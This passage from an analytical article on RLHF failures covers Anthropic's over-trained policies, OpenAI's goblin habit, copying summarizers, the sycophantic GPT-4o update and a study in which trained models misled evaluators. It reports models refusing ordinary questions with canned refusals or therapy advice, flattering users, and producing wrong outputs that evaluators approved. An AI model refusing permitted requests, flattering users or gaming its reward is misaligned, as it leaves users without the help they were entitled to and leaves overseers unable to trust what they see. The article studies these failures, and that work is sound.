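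These scores come from the reward itself, so they can't show that the replies had become worse, but they do show which part of the reward was easier to score well on. This fits the team's explanation that a policy can score very well on red-teaming prompts just by recognizing a harmful request and replying with something like "I can't answer that". The split-data test described earlier would probably have missed the fault, because both halves of the data came from the same procedure.

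More recent work on the same public dataset supports this diagnosis. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained 54 reward models, each on the helpfulness comparisons, the harmlessness comparisons or both. The harmlessness-only models learned to prefer refusals almost regardless of the question. They ranked the refusal first 98.7% of the time on a set of prompts that a model should refuse, but ranked the answer first only 5.8% of the time on the matching set that a model should answer, where guessing would have achieved 50%. These were small models from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families, so the exact figures may not apply to Anthropic's much larger ones.

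Anthropic partly fixed this by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in the reinforcement learning. This trains the policy more on being useful, but it doesn't add the missing examples of good replies to harmful requests, and the team still saw traces of the old behavior in later models. For future data, the team recommended asking workers to choose the best reply. It had earlier tried asking them to provoke harmful replies while choosing the less harmful one, which confused some of them and caused labeling errors.

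Bai and colleagues judged the behavior a failure because it "greatly limited these models' utility", but they don't report how many policies had the fault or how often the advice appeared. They also don't compare the policies with their starting model on this point, so their evidence that RLHF caused the habit is a plausible explanation of the mechanism, not a measurement.

### Reassurance in Constitutional AI

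Later that year, Anthropic tried to train a model that was harmless without being evasive. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) replaced human labels for harmlessness with the choices of an AI model guided by 16 written principles. Some of the resulting policies were over-trained and responded too harshly to harmful prompts, or added boilerplate such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies to red-teaming prompts.

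In one published sample, the user asks whether white people are superior to other races. The policy clearly rejects the idea, then assures the user that they are "valued and worthy exactly as you are" and offers to listen. A person upset by their own thoughts might appreciate the reassurance, but nothing in the question suggests that this user needs it.

Part of the habit may have come from the stage before reinforcement learning, when a model repeatedly criticized and rewrote its own answers, following a randomly chosen principle each time. The team then trained the starting policy on the results. One of the 16 principles was to reply like a "caring, sensitive friend or therapist". With four rewrites per prompt, the model would have received that instruction at least once for about 23% of red-teaming prompts. The team doesn't suggest this link, and testing it would require counting the phrases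 in the starting policy's answers.

This case is only partly RLHF, because the preference model learned from 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness and 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness. The training procedure was otherwise the same as in RLHF. The boilerplate appeared in replies to red-teaming prompts, where the relevant labels came from the AI. The case is therefore good evidence of what optimizing against a learned reward can do, but it is not evidence that human labelers judged badly.

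The team tried to fix this by rewording some principles so that the AI would avoid choosing replies that were, for instance, "too preachy, obnoxious, or overly-reactive". It also drew a principle at random for each comparison instead of using one throughout, and made the labels less certain.

The last remedy limits how much a phrase can raise a response's score. When the AI reasoned step by step before choosing, it assigned probabilities near 0% or 100%, and the team clamped these to between 40% and 60%. A preference model trained on a probability $p$ fits it best with a score difference of $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. That is 4.6 points for a probability of 99% but only 0.4 for 60%, so a single label no longer trains the preference model to score a reassuring reply far above the alternative. Without the clamping, the policies learned to give more extreme responses.

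*Constitutional AI* judged these remedies "qualitatively", by reading samples. It reports no phrase counts before or after, and some samples from a later model still contain similar language. One response, to the question "Can you trust Asians?", objects to the stereotype, suggests therapy and ends with "I'm here to support you."

The paper also shows how much a verdict can depend on the judges' instructions. In the comparison tests, workers were told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies. Under this rule, the harmlessness rating of the policy trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness fell late in training. Bai and colleagues suspect that the policy was becoming increasingly evasive. Workers had probably rated the same canned refusals well under the earlier instructions, which asked only about harm.

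### OpenAI's goblins

The third case involved released products. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models had begun to use goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) collects phrases that users reported, including "because ovens are filthy little goblins", which is a decent joke as a single remark about cleaning an oven.

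After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. The company didn't find this especially alarming. The percentages don't show how common either word was.

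Mentions of "goblin" increased more with GPT-5.4, and a useful clue was that most came from one of the personalities users could choose for ChatGPT. This personality, called Nerdy, had instructions that asked for playful language. It produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so its rate of mentions per response was about 78 times the rate in all other responses.

OpenAI then compared reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with others written for the same task. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the outputs with these words higher, and did so in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, but OpenAI doesn't report by how much. Outputs with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, so the comparison can't establish that the word itself raised the score. Replacing "goblin" with a plainer word in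 the same output and scoring it again would have been a stronger test.

OpenAI also doesn't say in its post whether people or a model supplied the reward, though Mother Jones attributes it to human evaluators. The reward could have come from a reward model trained on human choices, or from an AI grader that compared each answer with a description of the personality. Only the first would make this a case of RLHF in the strict sense.

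The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but OpenAI found that mentions of the creatures rose during training by nearly the same proportion with and without those instructions. PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'* reports figures from the company's chart that suggest a more uneven spread among users. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, goblin mentions rose by 3,881% with the Nerdy personality, 737% with Quirky, 265% with Friendly and 64% with the default, and they fell with Efficient and Professional. The two measurements cover different samples, so both can be right, but the second implies that other style instructions strongly affected how often users saw goblin mentions.

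OpenAI describes a loop in which the reward makes creature metaphors more common in a model's outputs, developers reuse some of those outputs in supervised fine-tuning, and the next model could then learn the metaphors from them. The company found many examples with "goblin" or "gremlin" in the supervised data for GPT-5.5. It also found mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

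OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 dropped. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. That model never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI released it anyway and gave its coding tool, Codex, an instruction that banned mentioning creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query", as quoted in Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026).

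### Did any run fail?

The three accounts rest on different criteria and very different amounts of evidence.

| | Therapy advice | Reassurance | Goblins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion | Policies became much less useful | Researchers found replies harsh or formulaic | Users and employees complained, and word counts rose |
| Published evidence | A description | A few sample replies | Word counts and an audit of rewards |
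| Response | More helpfulness prompts | Reworded principles, less certain labels | Reward removed, data filtered, instruction added |

The therapy-advice policies come closest to failed runs. They gave this advice instead of an answer, which harmed each user who received it without needing it, and Anthropic changed its training as a result. The over-trained policies in *Constitutional AI* are harder to classify, because "over-trained" suggests that earlier checkpoints were better, in which case those runs had already produced usable models.

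No single run clearly failed in the goblin case. OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update over flattery, but it released GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 and did not withdraw them over the creatures. The company notes that people find the goblins either delightful or annoying. The habit was a defect in otherwise useful models, and it persisted because of decisions about rewards and data that affected several of them. An investigator who asked which run failed would look for the cause in GPT-5.5's own reinforcement learning, but the model's supervised data already contained the creatures.

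A rising count of a stock phrase is a reason to read the answers, because whether the repetition is a failure depends on whether the phrase suits them. Repetition can help, as when every reply to someone in crisis includes a helpline number. It also arguably matters only to people who read many answers, which most users don't. That is a fair defence of goblins in casual chat, but not of the therapy advice, which was wrong for many of the people who received it.

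### A test for repeated phrases

A reader with access to both models can count how often a phrase appears in answers to unrelated prompts before and after training. Wu and colleagues propose two measures that suit this purpose:

$$I = \frac{\text{answers containing the phrase}}{\text{all answers}} \qquad U = \frac{\text{answers where the phrase is unwarranted}}{\text{all answers}}$$

A program can calculate $I$, but $U$ requires people to judge each use in context. *Constitutional AI* prints six replies by its later model to one set of sensitive questions, and three contain "I'm here to support you". The phrase is appropriate in two of them, which respond to people describing abuse, but not in the third, the reply about trusting Asians. On this reading, $I$ is 3/6 and $U$ is 1/6. Six samples are far too few to estimate a rate, but they show how much the two numbers can differ.

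If training caused the habit, both measures should be higher for the trained policy than for its starting model on the same prompts, though several details can make this comparison unreliable.

- The starting model may already have the habit. GPT-5.5's supervised data contained goblins, so a comparison with its supervised version could show little or no rise. The baseline has to come from before developers reused the affected outputs.
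- Longer answers have more room for any phrase. In the Qwen3-8B experiment described earlier, answers doubled in length, which would nearly double $I$ for a rare phrase even if its rate per word stayed the same. Reporting uses per thousand words as well makes this visible.
- A search for exact words misses a repeated move. Anthropic's policy trained on human labels variously told users "I cannot respond to this content", "I won't respond" and "I'm unable to provide responses to this", the last when asked about the best career path for a woman. These are the same canned refusal in three wordings.
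- A large enough search will find some phrase that became more common by chance. Wu and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the phrases on one sample and counting them on another.

The rarer a phrase is, the more answers a reader needs to detect a change in its frequency. If therapy advice rises from 1% of answers to 60%, 20 answers from each model will reveal it. If "goblin" instead rose by 175%, from 1 answer in 10,000 to 2.75, a reader would need about 50,000 answers from each model before the expected difference reached two standard errors. OpenAI could measure such a change because it had ChatGPT's traffic, but most outside researchers could not.

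Comparable measurements are still scarce for the newest models. Wu and colleagues reviewed the evidence up to October 2026 and found mostly scattered user reports, many without the prompt or the full answer. A model's name may not identify which version someone tested. In September 2026, the Chinese company Xiaomi replaced MiMo-V2.6-Pro with a version that repeated itself less, released under the same name, so a before-and-after count for that service also needs the date of each answer.

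## Did the researchers agree with the labelers? Summarizers that copied their source

RLHF can also fail when the code, the training and the reward model all work, if the labelers reward something the researchers did not want. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues trained two summarizers that mostly copied sentences from the source. Because of this copying, the labelers liked the summarizers much more than the researchers did.

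Both summarizers were versions of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. They read up to 500 tokens of a text and wrote a summary of up to 75 tokens. One worked on Reddit posts from the TL;DR ("too long; didn't read") dataset, which includes summaries by the people who wrote the posts. The other worked on news articles from the CNN/Daily Mail dataset, whose reference summaries are the bullet-point highlights published with the articles. Labelers chose the best of four summaries 60,000 times for the main version of each summarizer as it trained, and the team retrained the reward model 19 times as these choices accumulated.

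The trained policies copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news, although nothing in the model's design favored copying. By OpenAI's count, only about 4% of sentences in the untuned GPT-2's summaries of Reddit posts came straight from the source, and about 8% in its summaries of news.

The copying was selective. The news policy started its summary with the article's first three words 78% of the time, but only 1.4% when the article opened with a label such as "Winner:". The team called the policies "smart copiers". They also pointed out that the untuned model skipped such openings too, so the policy may have learned nothing from the reward model except to copy.

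A copied summary isn't necessarily bad. For an article about Solar Impulse 2, a solar-powered plane, a reader could reasonably prefer either the policy's summary or the human-written reference. The policy copied sentences about how the weather had stopped the plane in China and turned an overnight stop into a stay of two and a half weeks. The reference left out the weather but explained that the flight was an attempt to prove the power of renewable energy.

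### Labelers, ROUGE and the authors

Researchers often score summaries with ROUGE, an automatic measure of how many words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written reference. If the reference is "The plane is stuck in China", the summary "The plane is grounded in China" matches five of the six words and scores 0.83 on ROUGE-1, which counts single words. "The plane is not stuck in China" matches all six and scores 0.92, although it is false.

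Ziegler and colleagues evaluated the summarizers using ROUGE, the labelers' judgments and their own reading of the summaries. The table shows the results for the policies trained on 60,000 choices. Each ROUGE figure is the average of three versions of the measure, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Labelers preferred the policy to the human-written reference | 96% | 84% |
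| Labelers preferred the policy to the supervised baseline | 97% | 80% |
| Labelers preferred the policy to the source's first three sentences | 45% | 40% |
| ROUGE, policy | 11.2 | 28.7 |
| ROUGE, supervised baseline | 11.9 | 31.1 |
| Authors judged accurate, policy | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Authors judged accurate, supervised baseline | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

The policy scored below the supervised baseline on ROUGE, but labelers ranked it far above. Neither measure is neutral. The baseline had learned to imitate the reference summaries that ROUGE uses for comparison, and the policy had learned from labelers at Scale AI, the company that also supplied labelers for the final evaluation. Ziegler's team called this kind of evaluation "perilous" because it can show that a policy fits the labelers' judgments, but not that those judgments capture what the researchers care about.

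The percentages also overstate how often individual labelers preferred the policy, because each is the share of articles on which a majority of three labelers chose it. If every labeler had the same chance of preferring the policy on every article, an 88% chance would produce the 96% figure, and a 75% chance would produce the 84% figure.

Labelers preferred the first three sentences of the text to the policy's summary by 55% to 45% on Reddit posts and by 60% to 40% on news, even though copying those sentences requires no training or labels. Each comparison used 1,024 articles, so chance is an unlikely explanation for either gap. The policies had therefore not found the best summaries even by the labelers' own standard.

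### An easy way to be accurate, or an easy way to label?

Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. Under their instructions, labelers looked for a summary that was useful, stated the important points accurately and made sense by itself. They were to count as faults any information absent from the source and, for news, any inexact quotation. The instructions didn't require new wording. Only 6 of the untuned model's 30 summaries on each dataset were accurate, so an occasional copied sentence would have stood out as reliable, and training would have reinforced copying.

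This explains why labelers preferred the copiers to the team's other models. The team also applied RLHF to the supervised baseline, and the resulting policies copied whole sentences only 6% of the time on Reddit posts and 30% on news. They had the best average ROUGE scores of the team's models. But they were accurate in only 11 of 30 cases on Reddit posts and 20 of 30 on news, because they often swapped names or merged sentences in ways that produced false statements. Labelers preferred the copiers in 80% of comparisons on Reddit posts and 74% on news, as a careful labeler who put accuracy first would have done.

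The first explanation doesn't account as well for labelers preferring the copied summaries to the human-written references, which OpenAI's researchers considered accurate and better at capturing the overall message. Their second explanation is that checking for copying is the fastest way to label, a rule they put as "if the summary copies, then select it." A labeler who finds the summary's sentences in the source can approve it without working out the source's main point.

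A rough calculation suggests that accuracy wasn't the only factor. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues, 2023) found that people rated CNN/Daily Mail references as faithful to the article 84% of the time. If 84% of the references and 97% of the policy's summaries were accurate, and labelers chose at random when both summaries were accurate or both were inaccurate, the policy would have won about 57% of comparisons, but it won 84%.

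Hurried labeling may not explain the remaining difference, because the 2019 comparisons did not control for length. Ziegler and colleagues also report no measurements of how labelers worked. A good test would have been to offer labelers three sentences copied at random, since a labeler who checks only for copying should like them as much as the first three. Without such a test, hurried labeling is a plausible but unproven explanation.

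### Failure or partial success?

The team's implicit criterion for failure is that the labelers rewarded a different quality from the one the team wanted. The labelers got summaries they preferred, but the researchers had hoped for summaries that condense a text in new words. Whether the run failed therefore depends on whose standard is applied, unlike in the case of the reversed reward sign.

The result could be called a partial success because the copiers seldom stated anything false. The supervised baseline wrote more natural summaries, but about three-quarters of its summaries of Reddit posts contained a claim that the post didn't support, so a reader who wants to know what is in a post is better off with a copier. Thirty summaries per dataset is a small sample, but the differences in accuracy are too large to be due to chance.

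*Extractive is not Faithful* (2022) catalogs the ways a summary can mislead even when every sentence is copied unaltered from its source. A copied "he" may refer to someone the summary never names, or a sentence beginning with "however" may follow a sentence it wasn't written to contrast with. Ziegler et al. counted a summary as accurate if the source supported its statements, which could miss some of these problems.

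A stronger objection is that labelers preferred the first three sentences of the source to the trained model's summaries, even though those sentences are also copied and take no training to produce. Training on the 60,000 choices did improve on the supervised baseline, but it didn't produce a summarizer that anyone had a clear reason to use instead of a simple program that copies the first three sentences.

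### How often did labelers and researchers agree?

Ziegler and colleagues' paper gives conflicting figures for how often the researchers agreed with the labelers. The main text reports 38% agreement on the sentiment task and 46% on Reddit summaries. A table in the appendix reports 44% and 38%, and lists the main text's figures as agreement between pairs of labelers. The researchers probably copied the main text's figures from the wrong row, since the table lists every pairing with its margin of error.

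The correction matters for the copying case because, according to the table, labelers judging Reddit summaries agreed with each other (46%) more often than with the researchers (38%), while on sentiment they agreed with the researchers more often. Labelers would produce the Reddit pattern if they shared a standard that the researchers didn't hold. The evidence is weak, because the researcher–labeler figure has a standard error of 5 points and rests on only 100 queries. All of those queries came from the untuned model, which rarely copied, so the figure is a poor measure of how far the two groups disagreed over copied summaries. The team gives no such figure for news, where copying was most extreme.

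Scale's quality control might not have caught a shortcut that labelers shared, either. The company tested freelancers on examples where several trusted labelers had agreed, and removed those who did badly. This filters out careless freelancers, but if the trusted labelers also favored copied text, the test would have favored freelancers who did the same.

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues, who included several members of the 2019 team, switched to the batched labeling that team had planned, which left time to check the labels. New labelers went through paid training in which they learned which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The team kept only those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. Researchers answered questions in a shared chat room, held video calls about disagreements and dismissed the weakest labelers. They paid by the hour, so labelers earned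 nothing extra by rushing.

The team also had labelers write down what each summary seemed to mean before reading the post. At that stage, a labeler can't check for copying and has to notice whether the summary makes sense on its own.

Labelers then agreed with researchers 77% of the time. It is tempting to set this beside the 38% of 2019 and conclude that agreement doubled, but the 2020 labelers chose between two summaries and the 2019 labelers chose among four. Two people answering at random agree half the time on the first task and a quarter of the time on the second. One common correction is

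$$\kappa = \frac{a - c}{1 - c}$$

where $a$ is the observed agreement and $c$ is the agreement expected by chance. It is 0 for random answers and 1 for perfect agreement.

| | 2019, best of four | $\kappa$ | 2020, better of two | $\kappa$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeler and researcher | 38% | 0.17 | 77% | 0.54 |
| Two labelers | 46% | 0.28 | 69% | 0.37 |
| Two researchers | 61% | 0.48 | 73% | 0.46 |

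Even the corrected figures aren't strictly comparable, because agreement also depends on how often the choice is easy. Suppose one of four summaries is clearly the best, and everyone is ten times as likely to choose it as any one of the others. Two people who see all four would then agree 61% of the time. If they see a random pair instead, half the pairs don't include the best summary and they choose between those at random, so they agree 67% of the time overall. Their $\kappa$ falls from 0.48 to 0.33 although their judgment is the same.

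In this example, moving to pairs lowers $\kappa$, so the change of format probably doesn't explain the rise from 0.17 to 0.54. The 2020 figure excludes comparisons where either person had no preference, and the summaries came from a better model, both of which may have contributed. Agreeing with researchers was also partly a condition of the labelers' employment. Their agreement shows that they had learned the researchers' standard, but not that the standard was right.

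### Did better labels stop the copying?

The 2020 policies copied much less. Stiennon and colleagues measured the share of a summary's word pairs that appear in the same order in the post. It was 46% for the larger policy and 53% for the smaller one, compared with 49% for each policy's supervised baseline.

Better labels may explain only part of the improvement. The 2020 policies used larger models and started from supervised ones. In 2019, the policy that started from a supervised model copied whole sentences only 6% of the time on Reddit posts, even though its labels were collected under the old system. To isolate the effect of better labels, the team would have had to train the same model on both sets of labels.

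When the researchers compared two summaries by the smaller supervised model, they chose the one that copied more 62% of the time, while labelers did so 58% of the time. The difference is within the margin of error, so the researchers liked copied text at least about as much as the labelers did. Within the normal range of copying, summaries that copy more are probably also more accurate, but the 2019 policies copied far more than that.

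### When the labelers had a point

Stiennon and colleagues trained on Reddit posts and used news only as a further test, partly because such simple copying already did well on news. Their trained and supervised labelers again preferred an article's first three sentences to the CNN/Daily Mail reference summary, rating the copied sentences 6.23 and the reference 5.54 on a seven-point scale. The copied sentences were about 50% longer, and adjusting for length reduced their score to 5.68, still slightly above the reference.

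The researchers suspected an error and read a sample of 143 of these judgments. In 20 cases, labelers had scored the copied sentences at least three points higher than the reference summaries. Thirteen of those 20 references omitted a key point, which the researchers attributed to the highlights being written for people who had already seen the headline. Ten of the 20 contained information that wasn't in the article. The researchers generally agreed with the labelers and concluded that it might be a mistake to treat the highlights as reference summaries.

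This complicates the 2019 verdict, in which OpenAI's researchers called the reference summaries accurate and cited the labelers' rejection of them as evidence of a mismatch. Some of the rejected references must have been bad. Later research also casts doubt on the references. Raters in Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues' experiment scored them below most automatic systems, and *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025) replaced the references with summaries written by language models.

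People who aren't in a hurry can also prefer copied text. One freelance writer in the 2023 experiment paraphrased heavily when writing summaries but, when judging, preferred a model's summaries to those of human writers 57% of the time, even though the model copied much more. With only 100 pairs this could be chance, but people may judge summaries by a different standard from the one they use when writing them.

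The 2019 verdict holds up better for Reddit posts. In 2019, labelers preferred the first three sentences of a post to its author's own summary by 97% to 3%. In 2020, the new labelers rated this kind of copying poorly, and the reward models trained on their choices more often scored the author's summary higher. The data may explain part of the reversal, because the 2020 team had filtered out very short summaries, which were usually poor. But a change this large suggests that the 2019 labelers did apply a different standard to Reddit posts, and that training and supervision changed it.

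### Whose judgment should decide?

Stiennon and colleagues (2020) defined their task as producing the best possible summaries "according to our judgments". Under that definition, a labeler who disagrees with the researchers has made a mistake. They accept this for summaries, but write that researchers' labels are probably not the right "gold standard" for tasks where people disagree about the right behavior. They recommend hiring labelers from the groups the technology affects.

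Disagreement between groups of judges remains common. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) examined MT-Bench, a chatbot benchmark for which the benchmark's creators and recruited experts had judged the same answers. Even among the 246 cases where each group was unanimous, the two groups picked opposite winners 8.5% of the time. In a second dataset, crowd workers and experts did so 9.2% of the time. In each dataset, the two groups still ranked the six models in the same order, because their disagreements largely canceled out. Jha suspects that these disagreements matter more in training, since a reward model learns from individual comparisons, but didn't test this. With the summarizers that copied their source, the difference between the researchers' and labelers' standards seems not to have canceled out.

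Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, ask whether labelers' answers are preferences at all. In one dataset, one person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. For 18.6% of prompts in another dataset, removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on whether the prompt was harmful. They recommend testing labelers for consistency before training on their answers, but accept that choices between clearly better and worse responses are probably sound.

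A consistency test would not have caught the problem in 2019, because a labeler who always picks the copied summary is consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that repeated questions can't detect people who understand "helpful" differently from the researchers but apply their own meaning every time. Finding such people requires asking them how they interpret the instructions or comparing their choices with another group's.

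People's explanations of their choices can also be unreliable. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people choose between pairs of AI responses and then justify their choices. On 200 occasions, the justification page secretly swapped in the response they had rejected, and 91% of the time they didn't report the swap. Many praised the response they had turned down. Wu concludes that the preferences used in RLHF are less stable than the method assumes. The experiment is better evidence about explanations than about choices, because the swap came after the choice and an ordinary labeling system would have recorded the original one.

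Replacing labelers with users would not necessarily stop judges from relying on shortcuts. In *Search Arena* (2025), which collected users' votes on answers from AI search tools, people favored answers with more citations, and irrelevant citations helped an answer almost as much as ones that supported its claims. Like a copied sentence, a citation is easy to spot and suggests accuracy. But users of *SciArena* (2025), a platform for questions about scientific literature, clearly preferred relevant, correctly attributed citations.

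Part of the dispute over summaries doesn't depend on whose preference counts. Anyone can check a summary's claims against the source, or list the source's main points and see which are missing. The rest, such as whether a summary should use new words, is a matter of taste, and the intended readers have a better claim to decide it than researchers or labelers. Ziegler and colleagues suggested having labelers describe or correct what is wrong with a summary instead of choosing a favorite, which would separate checkable faults from matters of taste. In the 2020 check of news summaries, the labelers' written explanations partly served this purpose. The researchers could compare each reference summary with its article, so they didn't have to trust that the explanations were the labelers' real reasons.

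## Did the result hold up with users and known answers? The GPT-4o update and a disputed study

For an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, OpenAI added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes from ChatGPT users. The updated model did well on the company's tests, but OpenAI withdrew it within days of release because it flattered people. Users don't catch every fault that a company's tests miss, because people often approve of wrong answers. Finding those errors requires questions with known answers.

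### An update that passed its tests

OpenAI wrote on May 2 that, besides flattering users, the model had validated their doubts, fueled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The company treated this as a safety concern, partly because many people had come to rely on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

Its process for reviewing a model before launch had four main parts.

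| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus questions on topics such as suicide and health | No problem reported |
| Hands-on testing | Experts' impressions of the model in conversation | Some testers felt that its behavior was slightly off |
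| A/B test | Votes, side-by-side preferences and usage among a small group of users | Users seemed to like it |

OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) in GPT-4o for some time. But it hadn't asked its testers to look for sycophancy, and no launch test measured it. Some testers were more concerned about the change in the model's tone and style. OpenAI launched the update despite their concerns because users in the A/B test had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

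The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed. Its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, which also supplied one of the training rewards. A model trained to win votes should get more of them whether or not its answers have improved, so the votes were not an independent check. The usage figures may have had a similar bias, since people may well return more often to a model that praises them.

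OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, it had concluded that the model was not behaving as expected. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly, and on Monday, April 28, it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. A transcript from that Monday could come from the new model with the corrected prompt or from the old model, so it would not show the update as first released.

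### How users' votes could tip the balance

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals and gives each a weight, so the total reward is roughly a weighted sum:

$$R = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \dots$$

Each $r$ is the score from one signal and each $w$ is its weight. Adding a signal can reduce the influence of the others even if their weights stay the same, because the new signal now accounts for some of the difference between high and low totals.

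OpenAI's early assessment was that the update's combined changes had weakened a primary reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy. It gave the use of thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes as an example of such a change. These votes are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favor agreeable answers. The update also changed the use of memory and fresher data. OpenAI had seen cases where memory made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

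Changes that look harmless separately can do damage together, as in this invented example. A flattering answer starts out earning 0.5 points less than a plain one, and each of three planned changes raises the flattering answer's reward by 0.2 points relative to the plain one. The starting model flatters users in 20% of its answers, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The table gives the best possible policy's share of flattering answers, calculated as in the earlier example of the kind sentence.

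| Changes adopted | Reward for flattery minus reward for a plain answer | Share of flattering answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.5 | 0.2% |
| Any one | −0.3 | 1.2% |
| Any two | −0.1 | 8% |
| All three | +0.1 | 40% |

A team that tested each change separately would find flattery in about 1% of answers and might reasonably approve all three. The example assumes that the effects add up, and it treats every change as a reward, although the votes are the only new reward that OpenAI names. The company hasn't published its weights. To confirm its assessment, OpenAI would need to repeat the training without the votes and measure how much flattery remained. Its account doesn't describe such an experiment.

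OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. A vote records how a user feels when reading an answer. If the model encourages a user to quit a job, the user may give a thumbs-up that evening and regret the decision a month later, but the reward includes only the thumbs-up. OpenAI planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which is closer to what it wants but much slower to measure.

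### Withdrawal as a criterion

OpenAI set no numerical threshold for failure. Its account suggests that it judged the update a failure because the model's behavior in use fell short of the company's expectations and of the Model Spec, its written description of how its models should behave, even though the measures used to approve the launch had come out well. The Model Spec explicitly discourages sycophancy, so the verdict is more than a matter of taste, and readers can compare the behavior with a published standard.

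Neither statement backs the verdict with figures for how often the updated model or the earlier one flattered users. OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced, but it may still have flattered users at times.

A withdrawal is good evidence that a developer considers a model worse overall than the one it replaced. Keeping a model in service is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong with it, since the fault may be minor, the model may be better in other ways, or the company may have no suitable earlier version to restore. OpenAI, for instance, released GPT-5.5 despite its goblins.

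Before the April update, the tests that could block a launch mostly covered malicious use, and OpenAI used its tests for hallucination and deception mainly to track progress. Afterward, it began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also committed to treating problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence is a tester's impression and the A/B results are good. This rule could have stopped the April update, but it will probably also delay some good models, because testers' impressions are sometimes wrong.

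Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after poor results in alignment tests. The article doesn't trace those results to human-feedback training, and the case would belong here only if a source did.

### Approval without correctness

Users can complain about flattery they notice, but they have no reason to complain about a wrong answer they believe. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) therefore tested whether training made models correct more often or only more convincing.

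They used two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, from a dataset called QuALITY, the model answered a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens. The team reduced the four possible answers to two, the right one and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to choose one and argue for it. In the programming task, from a dataset called APPS, the model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed all the problem's unit tests. Each test runs the program on one input and checks the output, and a problem had 34 tests on average.

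The team trained three policies with PPO, each with a different reward.

- For the first reading policy, the reward model learned from people's judgments of answers and arguments in the same kind of task.
- For the second, the reward model learned from 38,716 comparisons by users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers to their own prompts.
- For programming, the team had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so it rewarded any program that passed the two easiest unit tests. A pilot study had found that people checked each program with only 2.4 simple tests on average.

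The programming reward correlated with people's verdicts (0.59) about as strongly as those verdicts correlated with each other (0.63). But it only imitates human feedback, so the programming experiment isn't strictly RLHF.

The evaluators were 35 freelancers with experience in reading tasks and 10 students who knew Python. The freelancers had the passage and three minutes per question, while the students had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own inputs. For 250 questions in each dataset, the evaluators judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which, and they were paid more for correct judgments.

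| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three experiments. Wen and colleagues judged the result by checking the evaluators' judgments against the known answers and measuring their errors. Preference comparisons can't replace this check, because all three policies would have looked like successes if the team had measured only approval.

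The evaluators' overall error rate is more informative than the share of wrong outputs they approved, because an evaluator who approves everything approves every wrong output, however the model was trained. With the task-specific reward, the error rate reached 58.5%, which is worse than chance. The general reward had a milder effect, raising the error rate by 7.4 points. About half of that policy's answers were wrong, so the 23.5-point rise in the share of wrong answers approved would by itself have added about 12 points. The evaluators were therefore probably accepting more right answers too. This estimate is rough, because the team calculated the share of wrong answers approved only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

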